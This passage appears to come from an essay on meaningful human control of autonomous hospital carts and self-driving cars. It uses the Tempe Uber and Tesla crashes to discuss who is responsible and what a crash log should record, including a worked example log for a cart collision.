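- *Tracing*: it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that they are responsible for its effects.

Meaningful control is different from control authority. The nurse who sends a cart to ward 4 may have meaningful control of it without touching a joystick, and an operator using a joystick may lack it if the camera picture has frozen.

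In series autonomy, tracking is the harder condition. A cart that stops for visitors but drives under the tape into an infected corridor responds to one important reason and fails to respond to another. The Tempe car failed in the same way, because its software had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Tracing in that case extends beyond Vasquez to others at Uber. The company trained its staff for jaywalking pedestrians, so people there knew of a danger that the software was not built to handle. But Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. It is hard to name one person there who both understood the risk and had accepted responsibility for it.

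In interleaved autonomy, tracing is most likely to fail around the handover. The operator may not yet know what the cart is doing, while the engineers may assume the operator does. The rule that the side in control keeps control until the other confirms helps, because there is always a driver who has accepted the task.

In parallel autonomy, the robot's motion follows the porter's reasons almost directly, so tracking is usually good. A filter that stops the robot for a visitor doesn't weaken the porter's control in this sense, since the porter presumably doesn't want to hit anyone. The filter does weaken that control when it stops the robot at the plastic strip curtain, where the porter has a good reason to go on. Tracing requires the porter to know what the filter can't detect, such as a glass door, and this depends on training.

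The test is useful to designers because they can apply it before anything goes wrong. It is less useful to a court because it doesn't produce percentages of responsibility, and several people may meet the tracing condition at once.

### Choosing the order or the risk

These ideas can also excuse people too easily. A person who chose to give an order or take a risk should answer for it, whatever the machine did afterwards. The prosecutor in the Tempe case told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB called this deliberate, and nothing in the car's design forced her to. McGee likewise chose to reach for a phone at 62 mph.

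British law includes a version of this reply. If the only cause of an accident is that the person in charge carelessly let a car start driving itself when it was not appropriate, that person can't claim for their own injuries.

The reply is right, but it applies only to risks that the person knew or should have known about and could have avoided. A nurse who sends a cart to ward 4 just after seeing a cleaner wash the floor there, and who knows that the cart can't stop well on wet floors, has chosen the risk that it won't stop in time, but not the risk that its scanner will fail.

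People far from the robot can also be responsible. Someone at Uber decided to have one person in the car instead of two, and someone at the hospital decides how many carts one person watches. They have more time to think about these decisions than Vasquez or McGee had to think about theirs. Moral blame, unlike damages, doesn't have to add up to 100%, so Vasquez's choice doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility for its own.

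### What the robot needs to record

All these rules depend on knowing what happened, and people's accounts often conflict. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet Uber's staff used to report problems. The tablet's data showed no input in the 19 minutes before the crash. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at work messages on a second phone, and that the television show was only playing on the first.

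A crash record can also mislead about who was driving. Vasquez switched the software off by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car had about 35 cm left to travel. A log that recorded only who was driving at the moment of the collision would therefore show her as the driver. US crash-reporting rules deal with this by covering any automated system that was active in the 30 seconds before a crash.

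A log that can settle a dispute about the cart needs to record the operator's command, the command sent to the motors, who had control authority, and why the safety supervisor acted or didn't. It should also record the measured wheel speed, because the wheels may not move as commanded. At Three Mile Island, operators thought a relief valve had closed because the indicator showed only that it had been commanded to close.

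Suppose the operator in the control room steers the cart towards a visitor who is standing still, and the cart hits the visitor at 1.2 m/s. The filter is the barrier filter with *α* = 2/3 per second, and the brakes need 0.3 seconds to act. The log might look like this, with speeds in m/s:

| Time | Operator's command | Command to motors | Wheel speed | Authority | Supervisor's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
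| 0.0 s | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Operator | Obstacle at 1.30 m, speed reduced |
| 0.3 s | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.55 | Operator | No obstacle detected, command unchanged |
| 1.2 s | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | Operator | No obstacle detected, command unchanged |
| 1.4 s | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | Operator | Contact with an obstacle |

Both the operator and the manufacturer have something to explain. The second column shows that the operator drove at a visitor, was still commanding 1.2 m/s when the visitor was in plain view, and let go of the joystick 0.2 seconds before the collision. From that column alone, only the operator would seem responsible. The third column shows that the filter first slowed the cart and then stopped doing so, because the scanner lost a visitor it had already detected, as the last column shows.

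The clocks must also agree. Because of a slight communication delay inside Uber's car, the NTSB could not tell whether the software had begun to slow the car before Vasquez took the wheel. For the cart, a link delay of half a second could make a timely command look late, so the log should record both when the operator moved the joystick and when the command arrived.

German law already requires much of this for driverless road vehicles. The keeper must store the commands that the vehicle receives from outside, the delay on the link, and the times when the technical supervisor approved a manoeuvre. The keeper must also record which safety systems were on or off and what triggered them. Such a record would have shown that Volvo's automatic braking was off in Tempe. For cars with a driver, the UN rules on automated lane keeping require a record of each transfer of control. No equally detailed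 duty applies to a hospital cart. The Machinery Regulation requires a record of safety decisions only for machines whose behaviour keeps changing as they learn.

A robot's log should record how the operator uses the pedals and levers as well as what the software does. After a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If the log had shown only that Autopilot was on, Tesla would have appeared responsible.

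It also matters who holds the log. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said for years it could not find the car's detailed record of the crash in the Benavides case, until an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it. The EU's presumption of a defect would help against a manufacturer that refuses to hand over a log, but less against one that never built the cart to keep one. A hospital can require in its purchase contract that the cart keep a log and send a copy to the hospital's own server. At 20 records a second and 40 bytes per record, the log would take up about 23 megabytes for an eight-hour shift.
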